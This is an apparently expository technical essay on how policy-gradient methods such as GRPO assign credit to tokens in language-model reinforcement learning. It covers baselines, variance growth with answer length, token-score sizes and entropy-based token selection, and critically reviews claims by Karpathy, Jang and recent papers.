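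The same reasoning applies when an agent makes a fatal mistake early in a long run and a shared coefficient penalises the sensible actions that follow. If the mistake has made success impossible, every continuation fails and gets the same penalty. The penalties on the possible next actions then cancel on average, because the action scores average to zero. Zhao and colleagues base a training method for robots on this fact, dropping the penalty on everything after the last unrecovered error.

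### Wrong turns in right answers

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, is much more critical of shared coefficients. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that reinforcement learning is "terrible". He imagined a model making a hundred attempts at a math problem, three of which reach the right answer. Training then raises the weight of every token in those three, including tokens from any wrong approaches the model tried first. In his view, this almost assumes that every part of a successful solution was the right thing to do.

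The description of the three successful attempts is correct. Each has a positive coefficient, which multiplies the scores of the wrong turns too. But whether training makes the wrong turns more common also depends on the failed attempts.

Suppose all hundred attempts start with the same text, and half of them then take a wrong turn. One of these 50 succeeds anyway, as do two of the other 50. With the group's average reward of 0.03 as the baseline, each success has a coefficient of +0.97 and each failure −0.03. The coefficients of the attempts with the wrong turn add up to 0.97 − 49 × 0.03 = −0.5, and those of the others add up to +0.5. The update therefore makes the wrong turn less likely, even though a third of the successes contain it.

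Karpathy (2016) had made much the same argument in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about training a network to play the video game Pong. If the player returns the ball correctly at frame 50 but misses it at frame 150, the update discourages the correct return in that game. Over thousands of games, however, returning the ball makes winning more likely, so correct returns should receive more positive updates than negative ones.

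This intuition is right, but counting positive and negative updates isn't quite the right way to tell whether a move will become more probable. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and a good move leads to a win 10% of the time while the alternative does so 1% of the time. The good move gets nine negative updates for every positive one, but it still becomes more probable because the alternative does even worse.

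Karpathy's complaint is wrong as a claim about the average update. But he also calls the method noisy, and the proof doesn't contradict that. The average is taken over every answer the model could write, and a training step uses only a few of them. If all three successes had happened to contain the wrong turn, that training step would have made the wrong turn more probable.

Other papers describe the coefficients correctly but draw conclusions that are too strong. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same coefficient, and concludes that it provides no credit within an answer. The shared coefficient cannot distinguish between tokens in one sample, but the average update can, as the examples of the greeting and the plan show.

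*TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, criticises GRPO for reinforcing a tool call whenever the run ends correctly, whether or not the call helped, and for penalising a correct call whenever a later one makes the answer wrong. Both criticisms are true of individual runs, but on average a call that makes no difference gets no credit, and a helpful call becomes more likely even if later mistakes often cancel its benefit.

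Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, make a similar claim about filler, writing that "Let me think" gets the same gradient update as the critical calculation "23+45=68". This isn't accurate even for one sample, because the two phrases have different token scores. And if "Let me think" has no effect on the chance of success, its average credit is zero, like that of the greeting. (It may well have an effect. A model that writes this phrase might go on to reason more carefully, in which case it deserves some credit.)

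### Relative to this policy

The critical calculation may also get much less credit than we'd expect. Suppose a model writes "68" after "23+45=" 99.9% of the time, and always fails if it writes anything else. Writing "68" therefore raises the success probability by at most 0.001. The token is essential to the solution, but making it more probable would barely improve the success rate.

Khandoga and colleagues measure importance differently, by hiding part of the finished reasoning and checking how much less probable the final answer becomes. Hiding "23+45=68" could make the answer much less probable, so the calculation would score highly. This test measures how much the answer depends on text that is already there, whereas the token advantage compares writing the token with whatever else the model might have written. The two measures can also differ on harmful text. In 3.5% of the passages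 they tested, hiding the passage made the right answer more probable, and Khandoga and colleagues argue that uniform weighting would wrongly reinforce such passages. That is true in a successful sample, but to know what happens on average, we'd need to know how often the model succeeds when it writes something else.

A token's advantage also depends on what the policy does after it. Plan B has an advantage of −0.3 because this model is bad at carrying it out. If the model learned to answer correctly 95% of the time after plan B, while staying at 90% after plan A, the expected reward before the plan would be 0.925 and the same plan B would have an advantage of +0.025. Training can therefore make a model less likely to choose a good approach that it hasn't yet learned to use.

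A logical error doesn't necessarily get negative credit either. If the model usually notices and corrects a certain mistake, making it only slightly lowers the chance of a correct answer. Trying a dead end first may even raise that chance, for example by ruling out a tempting but wrong approach. In that case, Karpathy's wrong alleys could deserve their positive credit, at least if the only aim is a correct answer.

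*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) has a theorem that makes this dependence explicit for whole chains of reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a right answer after correct reasoning, $\beta$ the probability after incorrect reasoning, $p$ the share of reasoning that is correct, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups, the expected GRPO coefficient is

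$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad \text{for correct reasoning and} \quad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad \text{for incorrect reasoning.}$$

If plan A stood for correct reasoning and plan B for incorrect reasoning, these would be +0.3 and −0.3, each divided by 0.49. The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, which is usually plausible. But if a flawed shortcut led to the right answer more often than sound reasoning did, the signs would reverse and the average update would favour the shortcut.

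The token advantages along a single answer add up to the reward minus the success probability at the start. For "So", plan A, right, they are 0, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4, or 1 − 0.6. Averaged over answers, the advantage at every position is zero. Token advantages therefore aren't shares of the reward, and they can't be used to divide the expected reward of 0.6 among the three tokens.

They aren't fair shares of the 0.4 either. Suppose an answer is right only if the model gets two independent choices right, each with probability 0.5. The success probability starts at 0.25, rises to 0.5 after a right first choice, and rises to 1 after a right second one. The second choice gets twice as much credit as the first, although both are equally necessary. If either choice alone were enough, getting the first one right would make success certain, and a right second choice would get no credit.

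### Hidden rewards for individual tokens

So far the reward has been a single grade at the end of the answer. Some researchers object that this is unrealistic, because a reader can judge much of an answer before reaching the last word. They prefer to treat each token as having its own reward, even if nobody can measure it. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes no difference for training. By its Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem, if an answer's grade is the sum of its hidden token rewards, we can estimate the gradient without bias from the grade alone.

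The proof uses the same fact about token scores. With the grader that gave 0.2 for opening with "So" and 1 for a right answer, the plan's coefficient was 1 in the token-by-token update and 1.2 in the single-action update. The extra 0.2 depends only on the opening word, which is fixed before the model chooses a plan, so it doesn't change the average update. In general, we can add the rewards of all earlier tokens to each token's coefficient without changing the average update, and every coefficient then equals the answer's total reward.

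He et al. allow the sum to be discounted, so that later tokens count for less, but the grade must still equal that sum. If the hidden rewards include something for sound reasoning and the grader checks only the final answer, the theorem gives no reason to expect that training will improve the reasoning for its own sake. The theorem also requires the samples to come from the current policy.

The paper overstates its result in places. It describes the theorem as providing an unbiased estimate of "any unknown token-level rewards", but the proof shows only that the gradient estimate is unbiased. A right answer in the three-token policy could earn 1 for its last token, or a third of a point for each token. Both schemes give the same totals and therefore the same gradient, so training on the totals can't be used to tell which one is true. He and colleagues also conclude that GRPO and similar methods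 are capable of "token-level modeling", but they define this as having an unbiased policy gradient, which a method can have without producing an estimate for any particular token.

The theorem also doesn't show that a single grade is an efficient way to train. The formula in the proof averages the reward over many answers that are identical up to and including a given token. GRPO uses only one answer, and He and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves "an apparent margin of error". They suggest that methods with a better estimate of this average at each token may learn faster. They propose one called TRePO, which samples extra continuations from points within an answer, but they haven't tested it and present its advantage as a conjecture.

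They cite an earlier comparison on programming contest problems. PPO, which trains a critic, solved 22.4% of the test problems, while an iterative version of DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, solved 3.2%. The two methods differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the value of estimating credit token by token. The title's "all you need" is fair if the gradient only has to point in the right direction on average, but a developer also has to care how many samples that takes. Sutton and colleagues noted in 2000 that REINFORCE, despite its unbiased gradient, "learns much more slowly than RL methods using value functions".

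## The noise in a single sampled answer

The greeting in the three-token policy earns no credit on average, yet the group of four answers pushed its logit by 0.125 towards "So". A push of that size is ordinary, because over many groups of four the pushes on the greeting vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The pushes on the plan are more consistent in direction. About 70% of groups push its logit towards plan A, 4% push it towards plan B, and the rest leave it unchanged.

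A long answer can contain thousands of tokens that matter as little as a greeting, and each of them adds noise to the update. The variance measures this noise as the average squared distance between the update from one sampled answer (its coefficient times the sum of its token scores) and the average update. Averaging over $B$ independent answers divides the variance by $B$, so if the variance for a single answer grows with length, developers may need to sample more answers as the answers get longer.

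### Why the token scores mostly cancel

Write $s_t$ for the score of token $t$. The squared length of the sum of scores is

$$\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|s_t\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} s_i \cdot s_j.$$

The dot product $s_i \cdot s_j$ is positive when the two scores point in similar directions in parameter space. An answer of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 squares but 499,500 pairs. If the pairs' dot products were all positive and of similar size, the total would grow with the square of the length.

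On average, though, every pair contributes zero. Take two tokens, $i$ earlier than $j$, and hold the prefix $h_j$ fixed. This prefix already contains token $i$ and everything before it, so $s_i$ can no longer vary. Only $s_j$ can, and a token score averages to zero at any prefix:

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i \cdot s_j \mid h_j] = s_i \cdot \mathbb{E}[s_j \mid h_j] = 0.$$

The scores of different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, and

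$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\|s_t\|^2.$$

Pang, Luo and Jin (2025), in *TIC-GRPO*, state the same result and handle answers of different lengths by setting every score after an answer ends to zero. The proof requires samples from the current policy, but the tokens don't have to be independent, and they usually aren't. For example, choosing plan A changes how large the next token's score can be.

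Consider a policy that writes 100 tokens, each "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5. It uses a single logit for all of them, because separate logits, as in the three-token policy, would make the dot products zero in every sample. Each score is +0.5 or −0.5. The square of their sum averages 100 × 0.25 = 25, so a typical sum is only about 5 in size, compared with 50 if all the scores had the same sign. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compare the sum's growth to a random walk.

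Measurements on real models look much the same. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer one math question 128 times and computed the gradient for each answer. The squared deviation from the mean gradient rose in proportion to the answer's length, though the main plot covers only some of the weights in the last layer. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) describes a gradient whose size shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ in longer answers. An average of uncorrelated terms would shrink this way, because their sum grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and averaging divides it by $T$.

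### From scores to updates

Suppose the mean square of a token score is at most some number $C$ at every position. The mean square of the sum is then at most $CT$. A reward between 0 and 1 can only shorten the sum that it multiplies, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(R\sum_t s_t\Big) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[R^2\,\Big\|\sum_t s_t\Big\|^2\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_t s_t\Big\|^2 \le CT.$$

The first step holds because the variance is the mean squared length minus the squared length of the mean. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. It still holds after subtracting a baseline between 0 and 1, since the coefficient then stays between −1 and 1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can produce larger coefficients, but in a group of 16 they can't exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. The bound is then 15 times as high but still proportional to the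 answer's length.

The reward has to stay in the same range however long the answer is. If every token could earn up to 1 point, the total could reach $T$ and its square $T^2$, so the same argument would give a bound of $CT^3$. Wei and colleagues note that standard bounds for accumulated rewards grow this fast. Some of the difference comes only from the reward's scale. Dividing the total reward by $T$ would bring it back between 0 and 1 and cut the variance by a factor of $T^2$, but also make the true gradient $T$ times smaller.

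### Jang's claim and correction

In May 2026 Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who had been rebuilding the Go program AlphaGo, discussed this growth with Dwarkesh Patel in *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*. He described a naive way to train a Go player. Two evenly matched players meet in 100 games of 300 moves, one of them wins 51, and training makes the winning moves more likely. If a better move than usual decided only one game, then only one of the 30,000 moves provides a useful training signal.

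Jang then said that the variance of such an update grows quadratically with the number of actions, $T$. According to Jang, labs avoid this problem by treating a language model's whole answer as one action, so $T$ is 1. Patel was puzzled, because the formula on the board already added the rewards together.

Four days later, in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (2026), Jang rightly withdrew the comparison. The two descriptions give identical updates when the only reward comes at the end. With a reward for each token, Jang concluded, treating tokens as separate actions should give lower variance, because it leaves out earlier rewards that a token could not have affected. The correction also gives a better reason for scoring whole answers, which is that good rewards for single tokens are hard to define.

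The conclusion about per-token rewards usually holds, but it has exceptions. Suppose "So" earns +1, "Well" earns −1, and the next token, whichever it is, earns the opposite reward. The total is always 0, so the single-action update is always 0, which is also the true gradient. The token-by-token update multiplies the second token's score by +1 or −1, which only adds noise.

Jang also kept a version of the quadratic claim, concluding in the correction that credit assignment is "quadratically hard in the worst case". The variance of a sum of $T$ terms contains $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so it can grow with $T^2$, for instance if every pair of terms has positive covariance.

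Token scores are uncorrelated, but the terms in the update are correlated because each is a score multiplied by a reward that depends on all the tokens. The variance of the update therefore includes the covariances between terms. Suppose the policy that writes 100 tokens earns a reward of 1 for at least 60 yeses and 0 otherwise. Only 2.8% of its answers succeed, and in those most of the scores point in the same direction. The variance of the update is about 3.7, of which the variances of the individual terms contribute 0.7 and the covariances 3.0.

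So every pair of tokens has positive covariance here, as in Jang's worst-case example, yet the total is far below the linear bound of 25. The bound applies to the whole sum, including the covariances. Longer answers have more pairs, so their average covariance must shrink to keep the total under $CT$. Bounded rewards and bounded token scores therefore rule out quadratic growth.

Quadratic growth can return if one of these conditions fails. For example, if the typical size of the total reward grew as $\sqrt{T}$, the same argument would allow a variance proportional to $T^2$. Pang and colleagues also prove that quadratic growth is possible when training reuses samples from an older model and corrects for the mismatch token by token.

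*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related claim about "variance amplification", that a single reward at the end gives the coefficients of early tokens much more variance than those of late ones. But without discounting, the paper's formula gives the variance of the reward equal weight at every position, so early tokens would be noisier only if the critic's predictions improved as the answer went on. The paper also claims that the mean squared update grows at least linearly if the token terms aren't negatively correlated, which is compatible with a linear upper bound.

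### What a baseline removes

The table gives the variance for each logit in the three-token policy with one sampled answer, first using the raw reward and then after subtracting a baseline of 0.6, the expected reward.

| Logit | Raw reward | Baseline of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting, $u$ | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| Plan, $v$ | 0.128 | 0.038 |
| Answer after plan A, $w_A$ | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Answer after plan B, $w_B$ | 0.062 | 0.012 |
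| Total | 0.342 | 0.123 |

The greeting's score is +0.5 or −0.5, so its square is always 0.25. The squared coefficient averages 0.6 with the raw reward and 0.24 with the baseline, so the variance from the greeting is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.150 with the raw reward and 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.060 with the baseline. The baseline removes almost two thirds of the total variance without changing the average update. The greeting still accounts for about half of the remaining variance, even though there is nothing to learn about it.

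A baseline can reduce the total noise and still make some parameters noisier. Here it raises the variance for $w_A$. Wrong answers after plan A are only 5% of all answers, but their score is large in magnitude, at −0.9. With the raw reward, their coefficient is 0, so they have no effect. With the baseline, it is −0.6, so about one answer in twenty produces a large update to $w_A$.

It follows that the expected reward isn't quite the best baseline. The one that minimizes the total variance is an average of the rewards in which each answer counts in proportion to the squared length of its summed score:

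$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|\sum_t s_t\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\sum_t s_t\|^2\big]}.$$

For the three-token policy this is 0.378/0.65, or about 0.58, and it lowers the variance only from 0.1229 to 0.1226. The gain could be larger when some answers have much longer score sums than others. Li and colleagues found large differences in this length between answers to the same question. They also compute a separate baseline for each position, approximating the squared scores from the token probabilities. In their experiments, training this way with groups of 4 answers matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. The coefficient then varies along an answer, but this variation isn't an estimate of what each token contributed.

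Developers don't know the expected reward, so they estimate it from a group of sampled answers to the same question. For each answer, a leave-one-out baseline averages the rewards of the other answers in the group. The answers are sampled independently, so this baseline doesn't depend on the tokens of the answer it applies to, and the average update stays exactly right. A group-mean baseline includes the answer's own reward, so it depends on that answer's tokens.

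In the sampled group, with three right answers and one wrong, each right answer has a leave-one-out baseline of 2/3 and a coefficient of +1/3. The wrong answer has a baseline of 1 and a coefficient of −1. The group-mean coefficients, +1/4 and −3/4, are three quarters as large. This factor, $(G-1)/G$, applies in every group, not just on average, so the learning rate can absorb it, and Han and Hu consider the two methods practically equivalent.

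Estimating the baseline adds noise. In the three-token policy, the variance per answer with leave-one-out baselines is about 0.175 for groups of 4 and 0.133 for groups of 16, compared with 0.123 when the baseline is the exact value. Larger groups reduce this added noise and also give more answers to average over.

### Noise relative to the gradient

The number of answers a developer needs depends on how large the variance is relative to the true gradient. Halving every reward would divide the variance by four, but it would also halve the true gradient, so the direction of the update would be no more reliable. Wei and colleagues divide the variance by the squared length of the average update and call the result the noise scale. For the three-token policy, the squared length is 0.0356, so the noise scale is 9.6 with the raw reward and 3.5 with the baseline of 0.6.

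For an unbiased method with noise scale $\nu$, they approximate the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where a cosine of 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. With as many answers as the noise scale, the cosine is about 0.71. With ten times as many, it is about 0.95.

If the three-token answer opened with 100 greetings instead of one, each with its own logit, the variance would rise from 0.123 to about 6.1. The true gradient would not change, because greetings contribute nothing to it, so the noise scale would rise from 3.5 to about 170. This is the linear growth that the bound allows, and reaching the same accuracy would require about fifty times as many answers.

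The noise scale can also be high in a short answer if the true gradient is small. For example, if a single choice is right 1% of the time and the baseline is the expected reward, the variance is less than 0.01 but the noise scale is about 97. Most samples are wrong, so a small batch gives almost no information about which way to move.

Wei and colleagues measured noise scales on two simulated control tasks, estimating the true gradient from about two million runs. When runs grew 40 times longer, from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose about 41 times for swinging up a pendulum (from 13 to 533) and about 28 times for a running robot (from 144 to 4,032), so the growth was roughly linear. But the policies were small networks, and the researchers didn't repeat these measurements on language models. In a language model, the true gradient could shrink as tasks get longer, and the noise scale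 could then grow faster than the length.

### One bit per answer

Another common argument about long answers is based on information instead of variance. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it carries about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is so predictable.

The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. It estimates that each token of that text provides about 3 bits of information for most of the training. An answer of 10,000 tokens with one pass-or-fail reward provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an answer of a million tokens provides less than 0.000001. The article describes these figures as upper limits. It adds that graded rewards could carry more than one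 bit, and that some of the information in pre-training text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, may not be worth learning.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses the same count to predict how few parameters could store everything a model learns from the rewards. Training on about 10,000 math problems with 32 answers each provides at most 320,000 bits. The article tested LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the smallest add-on had about 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. This fits the one-bit argument but isn't strong evidence for it, since a small add-on might be enough for other reasons.

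The argument is sound as a limit on how much information the reward provides, because once the model has written an answer, the reward only selects one of two possible updates. In the three-token policy with the fixed baseline, these are +0.4 or −0.6 times the same sum of scores. The count leaves out other information that reaches the model during a run, such as search results or error messages, which affect the scores of later tokens.

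*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the count but argues that reinforcement learning works so well because its few bits are all about succeeding at the task, while most of the bits in pre-training concern something else. This is reasonable, but the essay overstates it by saying that the only gradients in reinforcement learning point towards success. The reward may carry only information about success, but it multiplies the score of every token, including those in the greeting, which may have no bearing on success.

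The essay also points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning. The gradients from incidental tokens can't explain this difference, although the essay attributes it to them. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE multiplies the scores in successful answers by 1 and ignores the failures. If the samples are fresh, this update is the same as fine-tuning on the successes, including their incidental tokens. The baseline is a likelier cause of at least part of the difference, because it reduces the noise and lets the model learn from failures.

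The one-bit limit is a poor guide to how well REINFORCE assigns credit. Suppose an answer consists of 32,768 independent choices between two equally likely tokens, and exactly one of those choices decides whether the answer passes. Identifying the decisive position takes 15 bits, so it takes at least 15 answers. An observer who eliminated every position that didn't match the results could usually find it with 20 or 30. The noise scale of REINFORCE on this problem, with a baseline of 0.5, is 32,767, so the method is far from the limit set by the information in the rewards.

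But REINFORCE can learn without identifying the decisive position. If each choice has its own logit, the decisive logit moves in the right direction by 0.25 times the learning rate after every answer, pass or fail. The other 32,767 logits move by the same amount in random directions, which does no harm because they don't affect the result. In a real network the choices share parameters, so noise from the irrelevant tokens can also disturb the decisive logit.

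## Why equal coefficients do not produce equal updates

A shared coefficient multiplies every token score in an answer by the same number, but the scores can differ in size by a factor of a hundred. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO on fresh samples as "treating all tokens equally", which is true of the coefficients but not of the updates.

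### The token score at the softmax

Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ its probability. If the model draws token $k$, softmax gives

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Raising the sampled token's logit raises the first term at rate 1. Raising any logit $z_v$ raises the logarithm of the sum at rate $p_v$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = k] - p_v,$$

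where $\mathbf{1}[v=k]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. Measured at the logits, the token score is a vector with a 1 for the sampled token, minus the vector of predicted probabilities.

The table compares two prefixes, each with only three candidates.

| Prefix | Probabilities | Sampled token | Token score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "23+45=" | "68" 0.99, "69" 0.006, "58" 0.004 | "68" | +0.01, −0.006, −0.004 | 0.012 |
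| Start of a sentence | "So" 0.60, "Then" 0.35, "However" 0.05 | "However" | −0.60, −0.35, +0.95 | 1.18 |

The score of "However" is about 95 times as long as that of "68". Suppose both tokens have a coefficient of +0.25, the learning rate is 1, and the logits are free parameters. The update then raises the probability of "68" from 0.99 to 0.99004 and that of "However" from 0.05 to 0.070.

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) proves that the length of a token score at the logits lies between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the sampled token's probability. The paper extends these bounds to the inner layers by assuming limits on how much each layer can stretch or shrink a gradient. These limits multiply from layer to layer, so the bounds can become very loose in a deep network. The paper's measurements are more convincing, with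 the length of the gradient over all the parameters roughly proportional to $1-p$.

### Surprise and usefulness

The quantity $1-p$ measures how improbable the token was under the model and contains no information about the reward. In the three-token policy, the greeting and the plan both have a probability of 0.5, so their scores are equally large, but only the plan affects the result. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* that shared coefficients don't make the updates at all positions equally beneficial.

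A large score when a token appears doesn't mean that the token gets a large update on average, because surprising tokens appear rarely. We can replace the coefficient with the token advantage, as before, and average over the tokens $a$ that the model might draw at prefix $h$:

$$\sum_a p_a\,A(h,a)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=a] - p_v\big) = p_v\,A(h,v).$$

Suppose "However" has probability 0.05 at some prefix. When the model draws it, the gradient on its logit is 0.95 times its advantage. Averaged over all the tokens the model could draw there, the gradient on that logit is only 0.05 times the advantage of "However", because the advantages at a prefix average to zero and the terms containing $-p_v$ cancel.

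### Rare tokens in a training batch

A single batch can still contain many rare tokens with large scores. Yang and colleagues studied their effect in a 7-billion-parameter model learning to solve logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They sorted the tokens into four groups by probability and updated the model on one group at a time.

Updating only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities in nearly the same way as updating on all tokens. It even changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating only on those tokens did, which is possible because all tokens share the network's parameters. After the update on all tokens, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 that had positive coefficients became more probable.

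Yang and colleagues made these measurements with plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) points out that Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each parameter's gradient, which hides differences in gradient size between tokens. Large token scores can still decide the sign of a batch's total gradient, so rare tokens may dominate under Adam too, but these measurements don't show by how much.

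One of the paper's remedies gives low-probability tokens smaller coefficients. On the puzzles, it multiplied the coefficient by 0.715 for a token with probability 0.05 and by 0.997 for one with probability 0.99. This would only reduce the 95-fold difference in the example to about 68-fold. Even so, Yang and colleagues report a relative gain of 35.9% over GRPO on the puzzles for a 3-billion-parameter model. The gains were much smaller in mathematics, where the average score rose from 38.98 to 40.01 on one training set and from 39.83 to 41.09 on another.

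*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) argues that training eliminates valuable rare tokens, which it calls "reasoning sparks", along with irrelevant noise. Protecting the more plausible rare tokens raised test accuracy by 2.66 percentage points.

### Training on the most uncertain fifth

Another group of studies selects tokens by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is before it draws a token:

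$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Entropy depends on the prefix, while surprise also depends on which token the model draws. The entropy is 0.82 for the three sentence openings and 0.06 after "23+45=". An unlikely token such as "69" would be very surprising there despite the low entropy.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had an 8-billion-parameter model write over a million tokens of reasoning about competition problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The highest-entropy tokens, where the model was most uncertain, were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can change the direction of an argument. The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

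They then trained models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in each batch. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 70.69 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.59 when trained on all tokens. The gain was smaller at 14 billion parameters and only half a point at 8 billion. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other four fifths gave substantially worse results than training it on all tokens.

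The size of the token scores helps explain why discarding so many tokens does little harm. The average squared length of a score at a given prefix is $1 - \sum_v p_v^2$, which can't exceed the entropy because $1-p_v \le -\log p_v$. This average is therefore below 0.01 for half the tokens, so leaving them out removes little from the update.

But high entropy isn't evidence that a choice matters. In the three-token policy, the greeting and the plan each have an entropy of 0.693, just above Wang and colleagues' threshold. The final answer has an entropy of 0.33 after plan A and 0.61 after plan B, so a mask with this threshold would keep the greeting and the plan but discard the final answer.

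Later comparisons found little or no benefit in smaller models. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the entropy mask and Yang and colleagues' reweighting on three models with one random seed. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the mask on an 8-billion-parameter model. The benchmarks differ between studies, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

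| Study | Model size | All tokens | Most uncertain fifth | Smaller coefficients for rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8 billion | 53.71 | 54.23 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 14 billion | 61.40 | 64.39 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 32 billion | 66.59 | 70.69 | – |
| Lv and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 12.15 | 11.64 | 11.83 |
| Lv and colleagues | 3 billion | 18.53 | 17.86 | 18.32 |
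| Lv and colleagues | 7 billion | 29.05 | 29.88 | 28.87 |
| Li and colleagues | 8 billion | 34.39 | 34.35 | – |

These results don't contradict the large gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters, which neither study tried to reproduce, but they make it harder to treat uncertainty as a general measure of importance. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, a random fifth of the tokens scored 33.70, almost as much as the most uncertain fifth. On AIME problems alone, the random fifth scored 8.12 and the most uncertain fifth only 1.84.

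A random selection of tokens works well because it can preserve the average update. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) proves this for a method that keeps each token with a known probability and divides its term by that probability. So the fact that a model learns well from a random fifth of its tokens doesn't show that the rest were unimportant.

The gains in larger models could also come from something other than better credit assignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask encourages exploration, since it kept the models more uncertain during training. It also lengthened the 32-billion-parameter model's answers from about 5,850 tokens to 7,230 on average.

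Uncertainty can also be a sign of failure. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found more high-entropy tokens in failed answers than in successful ones, while low-entropy tokens differed little between the two. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) also found higher entropy in failed answers, across six training objectives and two model sizes, and concluded that overall entropy doesn't consistently predict reasoning performance.

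Developers also can't safely discard high-probability tokens. Masking them made GRPO significantly worse on Yang and colleagues' puzzles. Lv and colleagues found that masking every token with a probability outside the range 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 29.05 to 26.14, though this mask also removed very unlikely tokens.

### Pushing a token up or down

The update also depends on the sign of the coefficient. A positive coefficient raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others. A negative one does the reverse, but provides no information about which alternative would have been right. The table shows how a single update with a learning rate of 1 affects the three sentence openings.

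| Sampled token and coefficient | "So" | "Then" | "However" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| "So", +0.25 | 0.642 | 0.310 | 0.048 |
| "So", −0.25 | 0.557 | 0.392 | 0.052 |
| "However", +0.25 | 0.573 | 0.356 | 0.070 |
| "However", −0.25 | 0.623 | 0.342 | 0.035 |

Lowering the probability of "So" raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. "Then" starts out seven times as probable as "However" but gains over twenty times as much probability. If "However" was the right choice, this update barely helps. Lowering the probability of "However" further raises that of "So", which is already the most probable token.

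Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that this redistribution is useful because it follows the model's existing probabilities. They also note that negative updates barely affect tokens whose probability is already close to 1, so penalizing a wrong answer largely preserves the model's grammar. Their formula has an extra factor, the sampled token's probability, because they differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm.

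One experiment tested the two signs separately by training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on either only its right answers or only its wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems that each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
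| GRPO, with both | 76.3 | 95.5 |

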